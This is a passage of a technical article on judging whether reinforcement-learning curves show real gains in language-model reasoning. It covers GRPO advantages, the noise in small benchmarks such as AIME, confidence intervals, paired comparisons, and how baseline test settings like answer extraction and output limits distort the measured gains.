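# How to judge whether reinforcement learning curves show real gains in language model reasoning

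## What reinforcement learning curves show and what is claimed from them

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a family of training methods in which a model makes attempts, receives a numerical reward for each, and is adjusted so that well-rewarded behaviour becomes more likely. AI developers use it widely to improve language models at mathematics, programming and other tasks that require many steps of reasoning. The usual evidence that the training had an effect is a learning curve, which plots the model's score against the number of training steps. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, contains a famous example in which the model's score on a school mathematics contest climbed from 15.6% to 77.9%.

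Few people would attribute a climb that size to luck. Many other published curves are harder to interpret. For example, a small open model gains five or ten points, unevenly, on a test of 30 questions, and the researchers infer that it reasons better. Some researchers also draw conclusions from whether the curve is still rising when training ends. *PRISM* (Runwal, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) takes still-rising curves to suggest that its training "has not yet exhausted the available performance gains". Inferences like these may well be right, but a rising curve can also result from lucky sampling, a badly measured starting point, or test questions that leaked into the training data.

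### One step of training

In an older form of RL for language models, the reward comes from a second model, which developers train to predict which of two answers people would prefer. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024) explains that correctness in mathematics and code can be checked objectively, by comparing the final answer with the known answer or by running tests on the code. A program can therefore assign the reward, typically 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. This simpler kind of reward, called a verifiable reward, usually covers only the final answer, so a right answer reached by bad reasoning also earns a 1.

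An RL step is one update of the model's weights from a batch of its own scored answers. At each step of DeepSeek's training, the batch held 32 questions with 16 sampled answers to each, 512 answers in all. A program scored every answer, and the training code then compared each reward with the others in its group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma_r}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of answer $i$, $\bar r$ and $\sigma_r$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards for all the answers to that question, and $A_i$ is the advantage of answer $i$. The update raises the probability of answers with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of the rest, and a clipping rule keeps any one update from changing these probabilities too much. This method is called group relative policy optimization (GRPO), and much of the small-model research uses it or a close variant.

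Suppose the model writes eight answers to a question and two are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Subtracting the mean from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives each correct answer an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Some variants skip the division. In *Group Adaptive Clipping Policy Optimization* (2026), a correct answer in a group of $k$ with $c$ correct has an advantage of $(k-c)/k$, or 7/8 when one of eight answers is correct and 1/8 when seven are. With or without the division, a correct answer has a larger advantage, and so more influence on the update, when fewer answers in its group are correct.

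If all eight answers are correct, or all eight wrong, every advantage is zero and the question adds nothing to the update. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DAPO*, deal with this by throwing such questions out and sampling more until the batch contains only questions with mixed results. The zero has a consequence that matters for reading the curves. A question that the model never gets right gives it nothing to reinforce, so it is natural to suspect that RL mostly makes a model more reliable at things it could already do now and then. (Researchers disagree about this, as the last of the four claims below makes clear.)

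Papers define a "step" differently, so step 500 in one paper can represent several times as much training as step 500 in another. A step in DeepSeek's graph is one update from 512 answers. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, count a round of 1,024 answers and eight updates as one step.

### Three curves that look alike

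The quantity on the vertical axis varies too, and it is easy to slide from one to another without noticing.

Training reward is the average reward for the answers the model has just written to its training questions. It is easy to plot because the training loop already computes it. It often includes more than correctness. DeepSeek added a format reward, weighted equally with the accuracy reward, for putting the reasoning inside required tags, and Yu and colleagues subtracted points for overlong answers. The curve can therefore rise when a model has only learned to follow the format and length rules.

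A held-out validation score measures a model on questions from the same pool as its training questions but never used in training. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, set aside 1,000 problems from a pool of about 53,000 and sampled 16 answers to each every 100 training steps. They then fitted the scores with a curve that rises and levels off. Because the 1,000 problems closely resemble the training problems, the score shows whether learning carries over to more questions of the same kind, but little beyond that.

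An outside benchmark is a test that somebody else wrote, usually for another purpose. Khatri and colleagues plotted the score on one such test, a 2024 mathematics contest, separately from their validation curve, and took the rise as evidence that the gains extend beyond the training distribution. It is reasonable to use the two curves for different purposes in this way. Most disputes about RL and reasoning concern benchmark curves.

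A training-reward curve is useful for spotting a broken run but is poor evidence of ability, because training reward and test scores can each rise without the other. Yu and colleagues found that the final reward on the training set often had little correlation with validation accuracy, which they attributed to overfitting. *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR* (2026) similarly reports that standard GRPO reached much higher training rewards than a modified version of the method, without correspondingly higher test accuracy. Wang, Yang and colleagues saw the reverse when they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on a single problem. Its accuracy on that problem levelled off near 100% before step 100, but its average score on six mathematics tests rose by another 3.4 points between step 100 and step 1,540. When they trained on 1,209 problems instead, training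 accuracy was still rising after 2,000 steps, although test scores had stopped improving significantly around step 1,000.

### AIME and the other tests

Many of these papers use the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) as their benchmark. The Mathematical Association of America (MAA) sets it for students who did very well in an earlier round. The exam has 15 questions and lasts three hours, and every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. There are two versions a year, AIME I and an alternate-date AIME II, so AI researchers get 30 new questions annually. The UK AI Security Institute's *AIME 2026* test, for instance, consists of the 15 problems from each. The format suits RL research because a program can mark the answers and a blind guess is right only about once in a thousand tries. The questions are also hard. The median student gets between four and six of the 15 right,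 according to the background notes on Vals AI's *AIME* leaderboard.

AIME is now too easy to test the strongest models. Vals AI, a company that benchmarks AI models, has stopped running it on new releases. The top model in its final table, from April 2026, scored 98.13% on the 2024 and 2025 questions. MathArena, an evaluation platform from ETH Zurich and the Bulgarian institute INSAIT, found similar results on newer questions. In its May report, *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), GPT-5.5 scored 97% on both AIME and HMMT, another high-school contest. The report concludes that such contests no longer separate frontier models, and that their remaining value is in evaluating smaller models and comparing new methods.

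Small models still have plenty of room to improve on AIME. In the Vals AI table, Mistral Small 3.1 scores 3.54%, and some models score lower. *On the Opportunities and Challenges of Prefill-to-Autoregressive Cross-Model Transfer* (November 2026) started from a baseline of 59% on 135 AIME questions from 2022 to 2026. Academic groups can afford to train small models, and an AIME score lets them compare their results with those of everyone else who reports one.

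AIME's drawback is that it has only 30 questions, so one more correct answer raises a score by 3.3 percentage points. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) identify this as a main source of unstable results. The table shows how much one question is worth on other common tests. AMC is the contest that feeds into AIME, and MATH500 is a set of 500 competition problems, most of them easier than AIME's.

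| Test | Questions | Worth of one question (points) |
|---|---|---|
| AIME, one year | 30 | 3.3 |
| HMMT, February 2026 | 33 | 3.0 |
| AMC 2023 | 40 | 2.5 |
| AIME 2022–2025 plus AIME I 2026 | 135 | 0.7 |
| MATH500 | 500 | 0.2 |

### How a score comes about

During training, researchers save copies of the model's weights, called checkpoints, at intervals. Each point on a benchmark curve is the score of one checkpoint. The checkpoint at step 0, before any RL, usually serves as the baseline. In an evaluation run, a checkpoint answers every test question once. Because the model samples its answers at random, two runs of the same checkpoint can give different scores.

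In a hypothetical example, researchers test two checkpoints from one training run on the same five questions, four times each. For each checkpoint, they count how many of the four answers to each question are correct.

| Question | Correct out of 4, step 0 | Correct out of 4, step 200 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 4 |
| B | 2 | 4 |
| C | 1 | 3 |
| D | 1 | 0 |
| E | 0 | 0 |

The quantity of interest is pass@1, the share of questions that the checkpoint can be expected to answer correctly in one try. It can't be observed directly, so evaluations estimate it with avg@k, the average accuracy over $k$ sampled answers per question. At step 0, avg@4 is 8 out of 20, or 40%. At step 200 it is 11 out of 20, or 55%. Single evaluation runs vary around these averages. For example, the 8 correct answers at step 0 might be split across the four runs as 1, 2, 2 and 3, for scores of 20%, 40%, 40% and 60%. Someone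 who had only the 60% run at step 0 would conclude from the 55% at step 200 that training made the model worse.

Pass@k is the share of questions for which at least one of the $k$ answers is correct. Here pass@4 falls from 80% to 60% because the model no longer solves question D in four tries, even though average accuracy on the same answers rises.

Published values of $k$ vary a lot. Hochlehnert and colleagues list models that their developers scored on AIME 2024 using between 1 and 64 answers per question. *Training Specialist Models without Reasoning Trajectories for Domain Expert Distillation* (2026), an example of more careful practice, averages over 32 evaluation runs.

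All of this concerns one training run. A training seed is the random number that fixes the order of the data and the sampling during training. With a new seed, the same recipe might have ended at 45% or at 65%. Evaluating the first model more times cannot show how much the results vary between seeds.

"Saturation" has two meanings in this literature. MathArena's report calls AIME saturated, meaning that the best models score close to the maximum, whereas a saturated training curve has levelled off, at any score. Levelling off depends on the training data as well as the model. *RLVE* (2025) describes a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had stopped improving after more than 20,000 GPU-hours of RL on about 136,000 problems, but improved again when trained on a new collection of tasks.

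### Four claims

Researchers use a rising benchmark curve to support at least four claims, and each asks more of the evidence than the one before.

The weakest claim is that *the score rose on these questions*, meaning that the later checkpoint really has a higher pass@1 on this test than the baseline. Checking this requires an error bar on each score, and a baseline measured with the same prompt, answer length and sampling settings as the trained model. How the researchers picked the later checkpoint also matters, because the best of twenty noisy scores will look like a gain even if the model hasn't improved.

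The next claim is that *the recipe would raise the score again*. Anyone who wants to reuse a method, or to say that method X beats method Y, relies on this claim. A single training run cannot establish it, however many answers researchers sample from the final model. They can test it by training again with new seeds and measuring how much the results vary.

A curve on 30 questions may also support the claim that *the score would rise on new questions*. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025), a study of RL applied directly to open base models, describes gains on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023 as a sign of "remarkable generalization capabilities". But scores depend heavily on the set of questions. The 59% baseline mentioned above is an average over years with quite different scores, with 67.9% on the 2024 questions and 52.5% on the 2025 questions. Checking the claim requires testing both checkpoints on questions that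 appeared after the model's training data was collected, and on enough of them to treat them as a sample from a wider population.

The strongest claim is that *the model can solve what it could not solve before*. A rise in pass@1 is not enough to establish this, as question D shows. A natural check is to compare pass@k at a large $k$ before and after training. *SimpleRL-Zoo* reports that one model's pass@1 after training exceeded its pass@8 before training, so RL had done more than pick the best of eight answers the model could already produce. But eight tries is not many. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) used 256 and found that pass@1 rose steadily while pass@256 fell below the untrained model's level after about 300 steps. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked the problems that the untrained model had failed in all 256 tries and found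 that some became solvable during training. The two results are compatible, since a model can become able to solve a few new problems while losing the ability to solve a larger number of others.

The claim that a curve has not levelled off is a forecast about further training. The other four claims could all hold even if further training would bring no gain. Checking the forecast requires testing whether the slope late in training is larger than the noise in the scores, and how well a curve fitted to the early part of a run predicts the rest.

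## Putting an error bar on one checkpoint

Even the weakest claim, that the score rose on these questions, needs an error bar on each score, and published error bars are easy to misread. Hochlehnert and colleagues ran a 1.5-billion-parameter model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B, ten times on AIME 2024 and reported its accuracy as 28.7% ± 4.8. The 28.7 is the average of the ten runs. The 4.8 is their standard deviation, which measures how far a single run typically lands from the average. The error of the average itself is either about 1.5 points or about 6.9 points, depending on what the reader wants to know about the model.

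### Data noise and prediction noise

Prediction noise is the variation between evaluation runs of the same checkpoint. Data noise is the variation that comes from the choice of test questions. A score on 30 questions can mislead because 30 others of the same kind could have given a different score.

To separate the two, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the test questions as a random draw from a very large pool of similar questions. Let $x$ be the model's chance of answering a given question correctly, and let $s$ be the mark for one sampled answer, 1 or 0. The law of total variance then splits the variance of $s$ into two parts:

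$$\text{Var}(s) = \underbrace{\text{Var}(x)}_{\text{data}} + \underbrace{E[x(1-x)]}_{\text{prediction}}$$

The data part is large when the model finds some questions much easier than others. The prediction part averages $x(1-x)$ over the questions. This quantity is zero for a question that the model always or never solves and largest for one that it solves half the time. If the model answers each of $n$ questions $k$ times, the standard error of avg@k (the typical distance between the measured score and the true one) is

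$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\left(\text{Var}(x) + \frac{E[x(1-x)]}{k}\right)}$$

The $k$ divides only the prediction part. More answers per question therefore do nothing about data noise, whereas more questions reduce both.

We can work this out from the published 28.7 ± 4.8. Ten runs over the same 30 questions differ only through prediction noise, so the prediction variance of a single answer is 30 × 0.048² = 0.069. The total variance of a mark that is 1 with probability 0.287 and 0 otherwise is 0.287 × 0.713 = 0.205. That leaves about 0.136 for the data variance, which gives a data error of √(0.136/30) = 0.067, or 6.7 points. Averaging ten runs cuts the prediction error from 4.8 points to 4.8/√10 = 1.5. The squares of independent errors add, which gives the totals below.

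| Evaluation runs | Prediction error (points) | Data error (points) | Total (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.8 | 6.7 | 8.3 |
| 4 | 2.4 | 6.7 | 7.1 |
| 10 | 1.5 | 6.7 | 6.9 |
| 64 | 0.6 | 6.7 | 6.7 |

Sixty-four runs cost 64 times as much as one and shrink the total error by less than a fifth.

Counting the ten runs as 300 independent answers gives an error of 2.6 points, which is much too small for new questions (6.9) and too large for these same 30 (1.5). Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, tested this kind of pooling on 99 recent programming problems, which 16 models attempted five times each under each of two prompts. The pooled interval was about half the correct width for new problems and about twice the correct width for the same 99.

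The 6.7 is a rough figure because ten runs don't give a precise estimate of a standard deviation. If the run scores are roughly normally distributed, an observed 4.8 is compatible with a true value anywhere from 3.3 to 8.8. Researchers who have the results for each question can estimate the noise much more precisely. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Sida Wang, 2025) gives a simulated example with 100 questions and five answers to each. The estimate of prediction noise from the five run scores had about 500 times the variance of the estimate from the individual questions.

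The better estimate starts from $\hat p$, the share of correct answers among the $k$ samples for each question. The prediction variance is the average of $\frac{k}{k-1}\hat p(1-\hat p)$ over the $n$ questions. The data variance is the variance of the $\hat p$ values across questions minus $1/k$ times the prediction variance. Without that subtraction, leftover prediction noise would be counted as differences in difficulty. The total standard error is the standard deviation of the $\hat p$ values divided by $\sqrt{n}$, which doesn't require separating the two variances.

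Repetition helps more when the model solves more of the questions only some of the time. In the programming data of Zhou and colleagues, a model on average passed all five runs or failed all five on about 80% of the problems, so even unlimited repetition would have narrowed the interval by only 14% for the median model and 23% for the most variable one. In the AIME example, the figure is 19%. The programming tests used a sampling temperature of 0.3, which makes answers less varied than the 0.6 to 1.0 common in reasoning work, so I would not assume the 14% applies in other settings.

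Miller advises against reducing prediction noise by lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how random the sampled answers are. For example, a model's chances of success on the questions in a true-or-false test might be spread evenly between 0 and 1. At temperature zero, the model always gives its likelier answer, so every chance above one half becomes 1 and every chance below it becomes 0. This removes the prediction noise but triples the data variance, from 1/12 to 1/4. Lowering the temperature can also shift the average score.

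Repeated runs are still useful. *ReasonBENCH* tested ten reasoning strategies and ten models on six benchmarks, and its abstract reports that variation between runs was often large enough to change the rankings. Estimating the split also requires at least two answers per question.

### An interval for 30 questions

A 95% confidence interval usually extends 1.96 standard errors above and below the score. This method relies on the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent results follows a normal distribution. Miller recommends the method for tests with many questions. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, checked it on smaller tests by simulating 80,000 sets of test results, with 3, 10, 30 or 100 questions each, and counting how often the interval contained the true accuracy. The 95% intervals contained it only 92.5% of the time at 100 questions, and less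 often on smaller tests. Bootstrap intervals, which come from resampling the observed results many times, also fell short of 95%.

For one run with right-or-wrong marks, Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian one. With $\hat p$ as the score, $n$ as the number of questions and $z = 1.96$, the Wilson interval is

$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

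The extra terms pull the centre of the interval towards 50% and keep the interval between 0% and 100%. The Bayesian version first assumes that all accuracies are equally likely. After $S$ correct answers out of $n$, it takes the middle 95% of a Beta distribution with parameters $1+S$ and $1+n-S$.

| Correct out of 30 | Normal interval | Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 11.4% |
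| 9 | 13.6% to 46.4% | 16.7% to 47.9% |
| 29 | 90.2% to 103.1% | 83.3% to 99.4% |

The normal interval gives absurd results for scores near 0% or 100%. This matters for RL papers because untrained base models often score close to zero on AIME. For scores in the middle, the choice of formula hardly matters. Both intervals for 9 correct answers are more than 30 points wide, and no formula can make the estimate precise.

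Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, later ran simulations comparing methods on tests of 15 to 100 questions, using synthetic data and samples from real benchmark results. The Wilson interval performed best for a single right-or-wrong score, and Arawjo strongly advises against bootstrap intervals on tests with fewer than 100 questions.

The Wilson formula does not suit avg@k, because a question's average can be a fraction such as 0.3. For fractional scores, Arawjo recommends computing the interval on the logit scale, where $\ln(p/(1-p))$ replaces $p$. The multiplier comes from the t-distribution and is slightly larger than 1.96 (2.05 for 30 questions). For the 28.7% score, with its total error of 6.9 points, the interval is roughly 17% to 44%. This is only a reasonable approximation, because Arawjo leaves testing of methods for repeated runs to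 later work.

Very few RL papers report such intervals, but *STEPS* (2026) does. It gives a GRPO-trained model's AIME 2024 score as 77.08%, with a bootstrap interval over questions from 62.71% to 89.38%. On the 500 questions of MATH500, the same model's interval is only 2.4 points wide. The paper therefore does not treat gaps on AIME alone as significant.

### Questions that come in groups

All of these formulas assume that the questions are independent draws. Many tests break this assumption by asking several questions about one passage, or by translating one question into several languages. A model that misunderstands the passage may then lose all of its questions at once. Miller corrects for this with clustered standard errors. One first adds up the deviations from the average score $\bar s$ within each group $c$, and only then squares them:

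$$SE_{\text{clustered}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_c \Big(\sum_{i \in c} (s_{i} - \bar s)\Big)^2}$$

If a model tends to do well or badly on whole groups of questions, the deviations within each group add up and the error grows. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered error was about three times the ordinary one. On MGSM, which has 250 school mathematics problems, each in ten languages, it was nearly twice as large. On RACE-H, another reading test, it was only 10% larger.

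The 300 pooled AIME answers have the same problem, with ten answers in each group. The correction depends on the intraclass correlation $\rho$, the share of total variance that lies between groups. With $m$ results per group, the error grows by a factor of $\sqrt{1+(m-1)\rho}$. Here $\rho$ is 0.136/0.205, or about 0.66, so the factor is about 2.6, which brings the pooled error of 2.6 points back up to 6.9.

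Grouping matters when researchers generate variants of existing problems to get around AIME's small size. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, drew sets of 100 problems from GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark that produces many versions of each school mathematics question from a template. A small model's score had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when the 100 problems came from 100 templates, and 9.2 points when they came from ten templates with ten variants each. Ordinary 95% intervals contained the target score in only 51% of the draws from ten templates. Resampling whole templates, the bootstrap counterpart of Miller's correction, raised this to 85%, which is still too low because ten groups are too few to estimate reliably how much groups differ. Qiu got close to 95% by estimating $\rho$ beforehand from other questions and widening the intervals accordingly.

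### Comparing two checkpoints on the same questions

A gain of five or ten points on AIME is easier to detect than an interval of 17% to 44% suggests, because both checkpoints answer the same questions. If the test happens to be easy, it is easy for both, so much of the data noise cancels in the difference between their scores. Wang compares this with school exams. A student who scores 60% on last year's exam may have had easier questions than one who scores 50% on this year's, but the same gap is stronger evidence of a difference in ability if both students took the same exam.

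A paired comparison takes the difference in score on each question, $d_i = s_{A,i} - s_{B,i}$, and treats these differences as the data:

$$SE_{\text{paired}} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\cdot\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(d_i - \bar d)^2}$$

In the five-question example above, average accuracy rose from 40% at step 0 to 55% at step 200. The differences on questions A to E were 0, 0.5, 0.5, −0.25 and 0, which average 0.15 with a paired standard error of 0.15. Treating the two scores as if they came from separate tests would give a standard error of 0.285, nearly twice as large. Even with the smaller paired error, the gain is just one standard error, and five questions are far too few to draw any conclusion.

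When each checkpoint has only one run, all the information about their difference comes from the questions on which the two checkpoints disagree. Suppose that on 30 questions a trained model solves seven that the baseline missed and misses three that the baseline solved, a gain of 13.3 percentage points. A quick check that Wang derives from the sign test divides the difference between these counts by the square root of their sum. Here that gives (7 − 3)/√10 = 1.26, well below the conventional threshold of 1.96. For an interval, Arawjo recommends Bonett and Price's method, which adds one to each count of disagreements and two to the number of questions before applying the normal formula. In this example, the interval runs from a loss of 8 points to a gain of 33. The method outperformed Bowyer and colleagues' paired Bayesian method in its worst cases.

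Wang provides the most evidence on how large these errors are in practice. The study uses question-level results from many benchmarks to compare every pair of models, more than 100,000 in all. Some benchmarks have many answers per question (about 1,000 on MATH500), so the study can measure data noise and prediction noise separately for each pair.

The total paired error turned out to be quite predictable. For two models of similar accuracy $p$ that each answer $n$ questions once,

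$$SE(A-B) \approx SE(A) = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

The error of the difference is about the same as the error of one score. Without pairing, it would be √2 times as large. Wang explains this with a simple model in which the chance of success varies between questions according to a Beta($p$, $1-p$) distribution. This distribution is U-shaped, so the models almost always solve many of the questions and almost never solve many others. Half of the variance $p(1-p)$ is then data variance and half is prediction variance. If both models find the same questions hard, the data variance cancels in the difference and the prediction variance counts twice, so the total is again $p(1-p)$.

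For a model that scores 28.7% on 30 questions, the same theory predicts a standard deviation of 5.8 points across run scores. The observed 4.8 points is well within what ten runs could produce by chance.

To illustrate what pairing and averaging can achieve, Wang uses HumanEval, a programming test with 164 questions, and models that solve about half of them.

| Comparison | Standard error of the difference | Difference needed for p < 0.05 |
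|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, one answer per question | 6% | 11% |
| Unpaired, averaged over many answers | 4% | 8% |
| Paired, one answer per question | 4% | 8% |
| Paired, averaged over many answers | 1–2% | 2–4% |

Either technique alone helps modestly, but the two together help a great deal, because prediction noise usually exceeds data noise once the comparison is paired. On MATH500, the paired data error was typically less than half of the paired prediction error. Two checkpoints from one training run should be even more alike than two unrelated models, and Wang's training-curve example supports this.

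This differs from Zhou and colleagues' finding that data noise dominates, mostly because the two studies measured different things. Zhou and colleagues measured the error of a single score, which includes all the variation in question difficulty, while Wang measured the error of the difference between two models, where most of that variation cancels. The dominant source of noise also depends on temperature. On CRUXEval, a test of understanding code, Wang found that data noise dominated paired comparisons at temperature 0.2 and prediction noise dominated at 0.8, although the total stayed about the same. Running a checkpoint 64 times therefore does little to shrink the error bar on its own score, but it can make the error bar on the comparison with its baseline much smaller if the baseline is also run 64 times.

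Wang's data come entirely from tests that mark answers for correctness, and the analysis doesn't correct for grouped questions. The rule of thumb also fails on multiple-choice tests when models score close to chance. Averaging enough answers per question can make even a difference between 60% and 61% statistically significant, so researchers also need to decide how large a gain matters. A model with a higher average also isn't necessarily better for every use. If one model has a 60% chance of answering each true-or-false question correctly and another has a 90% chance, both will approach 100% accuracy when they answer many times and take the majority vote.

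### How many questions a gain requires

The paired error also tells researchers how large a test they need before they run it. In Miller's formula, slightly condensed, the required number of questions is

$$n = \frac{(z_{\alpha/2} + z_\beta)^2\,\sigma_d^2}{\delta^2}$$

Here $\delta$ is the true gain and $\sigma_d$ is the standard deviation of the per-question differences, including any prediction noise left after averaging. For a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real gain (80% power), the two $z$ values are 1.96 and 0.84.

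If $\sigma_d$ is 0.2, detecting a gain of 3 points takes 2.8² × 0.2² / 0.03², or about 350 questions, which is nearly twelve years of AIME. A $\sigma_d$ of 0.2 is fairly optimistic. Wang's paired and averaged HumanEval errors imply about 0.13 to 0.26, but in Miller's example the standard deviation is one third, and detecting the same gain takes 969 questions. A value of 0.2 also assumes averaging over several answers per question. If both checkpoints are as noisy as the AIME model above, prediction noise alone makes $\sigma_d$ at least 0.37 with one answer per question. Averaging ten answers reduces that part to 0.12.

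The next table gives the smallest gain that a test can detect with 80% power, found by rearranging the formula. The single-run column uses Wang's rule of thumb for models that score about 30%, which makes $\sigma_d$ about 0.46.

| Questions | One run of each checkpoint | Averaged runs, $\sigma_d$ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 23 points | 10 points |
| 135 | 11 points | 4.8 points |
| 500 | 5.7 points | 2.5 points |

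A single AIME therefore can't reliably detect a five-point gain, even with careful averaging, if the claim is meant to apply to other questions. A real gain too small to detect reliably can still come out as significant by luck, but the measured gain will then usually be larger than the real one.

### When only these questions matter

Data noise doesn't matter when the questions on the test are the only ones of interest. Wang's examples are a driving theory test whose questions are all public and a list of important open problems that someone wants solved. Wang argues that in most other cases people care about the ability behind the score, so they must count data noise. Wang criticises Terminal-Bench, a test of AI agents with fewer than 100 tasks, for basing its confidence intervals on prediction noise alone.

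For RL curves, the right error to use depends on the claim. If the claim is only that the score rose on these questions, prediction noise is the only noise that matters. With ten runs of each checkpoint and the noise of the AIME example, the difference has an error of 2.1 points, so a gain of more than about 4 points would be convincing. If the claim is that the model would also do better on new questions of the same kind, the error with $\sigma_d$ = 0.2 is 3.7 points, and the gain has to exceed about 7. Researchers go wrong when they use the smaller error to support this broader claim.

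Wang disagrees with people who defend small tests on the ground that their questions are very hard. Wang accepts that one success would be enough if a model solved a famous open problem, since lucky guessing can't explain it. But that success would be so informative only because almost everyone expected failure, which also means that such a test will nearly always end in failure and reveal nothing. If models regularly solve some of the problems, the differences between models are subject to the usual noise. This clearly applies to AIME for a model that already solves 28.7% of it, so one more correct answer out of 30 is not a breakthrough, even if the question was very hard.

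Wang suggests that small, hard tests would need to yield more information per question than whether the answer is right. Human examiners get some of this information from how a candidate reached the answer. MathArena has human graders mark full proofs in some of its contests, which have 6 to 12 problems each. Even so, *Beyond Benchmarks* treats these contests as too small to compare models reliably and uses them only to track the field's overall progress.

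## Checking the baseline and the test settings

An error bar covers only random variation. If a test setting lowers the baseline's score in every run, averaging more runs makes the estimate more precise but doesn't correct the error. A trained model can then show a large and statistically significant gain because, after training, the setting no longer lowers its score.

### How training removes a handicap

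To get a problem right, a model has to reach the correct answer, finish within the output limit, and write the answer where the scoring program can find it. Poor settings can cause a failure at any of these steps. The prompt may lack the chat template, the standard layout placed around questions during the model's training. The temperature may not suit the model. The output limit may cut off a long solution, and the answer extractor, which finds the final answer in the text, may recognise only one format.

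Lyu (2026), in *Same Answer, New Box*, gives an example from ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice science test. When asked for a runner's average speed, a 7-billion-parameter model ends with "The correct answer is B) 5 m/s" before RL training. After RL training, it puts the letter B inside a LaTeX command that draws a box. An extractor that reads only boxes marks the first answer wrong and the second right. Over 500 questions, the measured gain from RL is 30.6 points with this extractor, but 9.8 points when the same outputs are scored with an extractor that accepts either form. The problem nearly disappears on MATH500, where the model boxes almost all the answers it states, both before and after RL training.

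RL can fix such a fault because the program that assigns rewards also has to extract answers. In the earlier GRPO example, two of eight answers earned a reward. Suppose two of the other six reached the right result but didn't box it. The update makes those two less likely, just like the wrong answers, so the model learns to box its results even if its reasoning stays the same.

An answer that hits the output limit also scores zero, however good the reasoning was up to that point. Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, measures this effect separately. Slightly simplified, pass@1 is $f \times a$, where $f$ is the share of answers that finish and $a$ is the share of finished answers that are correct. The change from the baseline (0) to the trained model (1) is then

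$$\Delta\,\text{pass@1} = \underbrace{(f_1 - f_0)\,a_1}_{\text{finishing}} + \underbrace{f_0\,(a_1 - a_0)}_{\text{reliability}}$$

For example, a baseline that finishes 60% of its answers and gets half of those right scores 30%. If training raises the share finished to 90% and the accuracy on finished answers to 55%, the score becomes 49.5%. Of the 19.5-point gain, 16.5 points come from finishing more answers and only 3 from getting more of the finished answers right.

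Yang applied a fuller version of this split to 20 released RL models and the reasoning models they started from, using physics and mathematics problems. At limits of 4,000 and 8,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), finishing within the limit accounted for 82% of the changes in score. Yang then gave the original models 64,000 tokens on the problems where RL had helped most with finishing. On the problems picked at the 4,000-token limit, the original models' score rose from 44% to 80%, above the trained models' 68% at the short limit. On those picked at the 8,000-token limit, it rose from 38% to 59%, compared with 65% for the trained models.

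A short output limit can also hide a gain, because RL often makes answers longer. Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B finishes 65% of its answers within 2,000 tokens, whereas its base model finishes 98%. Yang therefore recommends comparing the two models at or above the output limit used in training.

### How much each setting matters

Hochlehnert and colleagues measured the effect of test settings on nine open models, six with 1.5 billion parameters and three with 7 billion. They ran each model 20 times with different random seeds on AIME 2024, AMC 2023 and MATH500, and varied the settings in further experiments. One of these settings, top-p, restricts sampling to the most likely next tokens whose probabilities add up to a chosen total.

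| What they varied | Values | Largest difference in score |
|---|---|---|
| Random seed | 20 runs | 15 points on AIME, 13 on AMC |
| Temperature | 0 to 1, in steps of 0.1 | 15 points |
| Top-p | 0 to 1, in steps of 0.1 | 8 points |
| Hardware | 5 computing clusters | 8 points on AIME |
| Evaluation software | 2 frameworks | 4.5 points on AIME |

The paper describes the seed variation as a standard deviation of 5 to 15 points, but the 15 looks more like the gap between the best and worst runs. On 30 questions, even a model with a 50% chance of answering each one correctly would have a standard deviation of only about 9 points. The paper's results table has no standard deviation above 8.9 on AIME 2024.

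Part of the hardware effect may also be chance. An average of ten AIME runs has a standard error of roughly 1.5 to 2.4 points for these 1.5-billion-parameter models, so the highest and lowest of five such averages would typically differ by 3.5 to 5.5 points even on identical machines. The evidence for a software effect is even weaker. One model scored 26.6% in both frameworks, and the other scored 22.2% in one and 17.7% in the other. With three runs each, that 4.5-point gap is less than two standard errors.

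Temperature matters most when comparing papers, because researchers choose very different values. For example, Oat-Zero and DeepScaleR are both RL-trained models, but Oat-Zero's developers tested it at temperature 0 with an output limit of 3,000 tokens, while DeepScaleR's used temperature 0.6 and a limit of 32,768. Higher temperatures generally raised the best accuracy a model could reach but made individual runs less stable. Higher top-p values raised accuracy without reducing stability. Hochlehnert and colleagues also found that lowering the output limit hurt accuracy, though how much depended on the model and the test.

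They also tried three prompts: a mathematics instruction inside the model's chat template, the template alone, and the bare question. Instruction-tuned models, which have had extra training in following requests, did best with the mathematics instruction and worst with the bare question. Base models, which lack that training, can do better with the bare question, so a template that suits the trained model may lower the baseline's score.

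### Which gains survived a fair test

Hochlehnert and colleagues then retested published models on six mathematics benchmarks, using the same software and type of GPU throughout. They gave each model a suitable template and tuned its temperature and top-p. They set the token limit at 32,768, or 4,096 for models built on Qwen2.5-Math. They ran the AIME and AMC tests ten times and the others three times.

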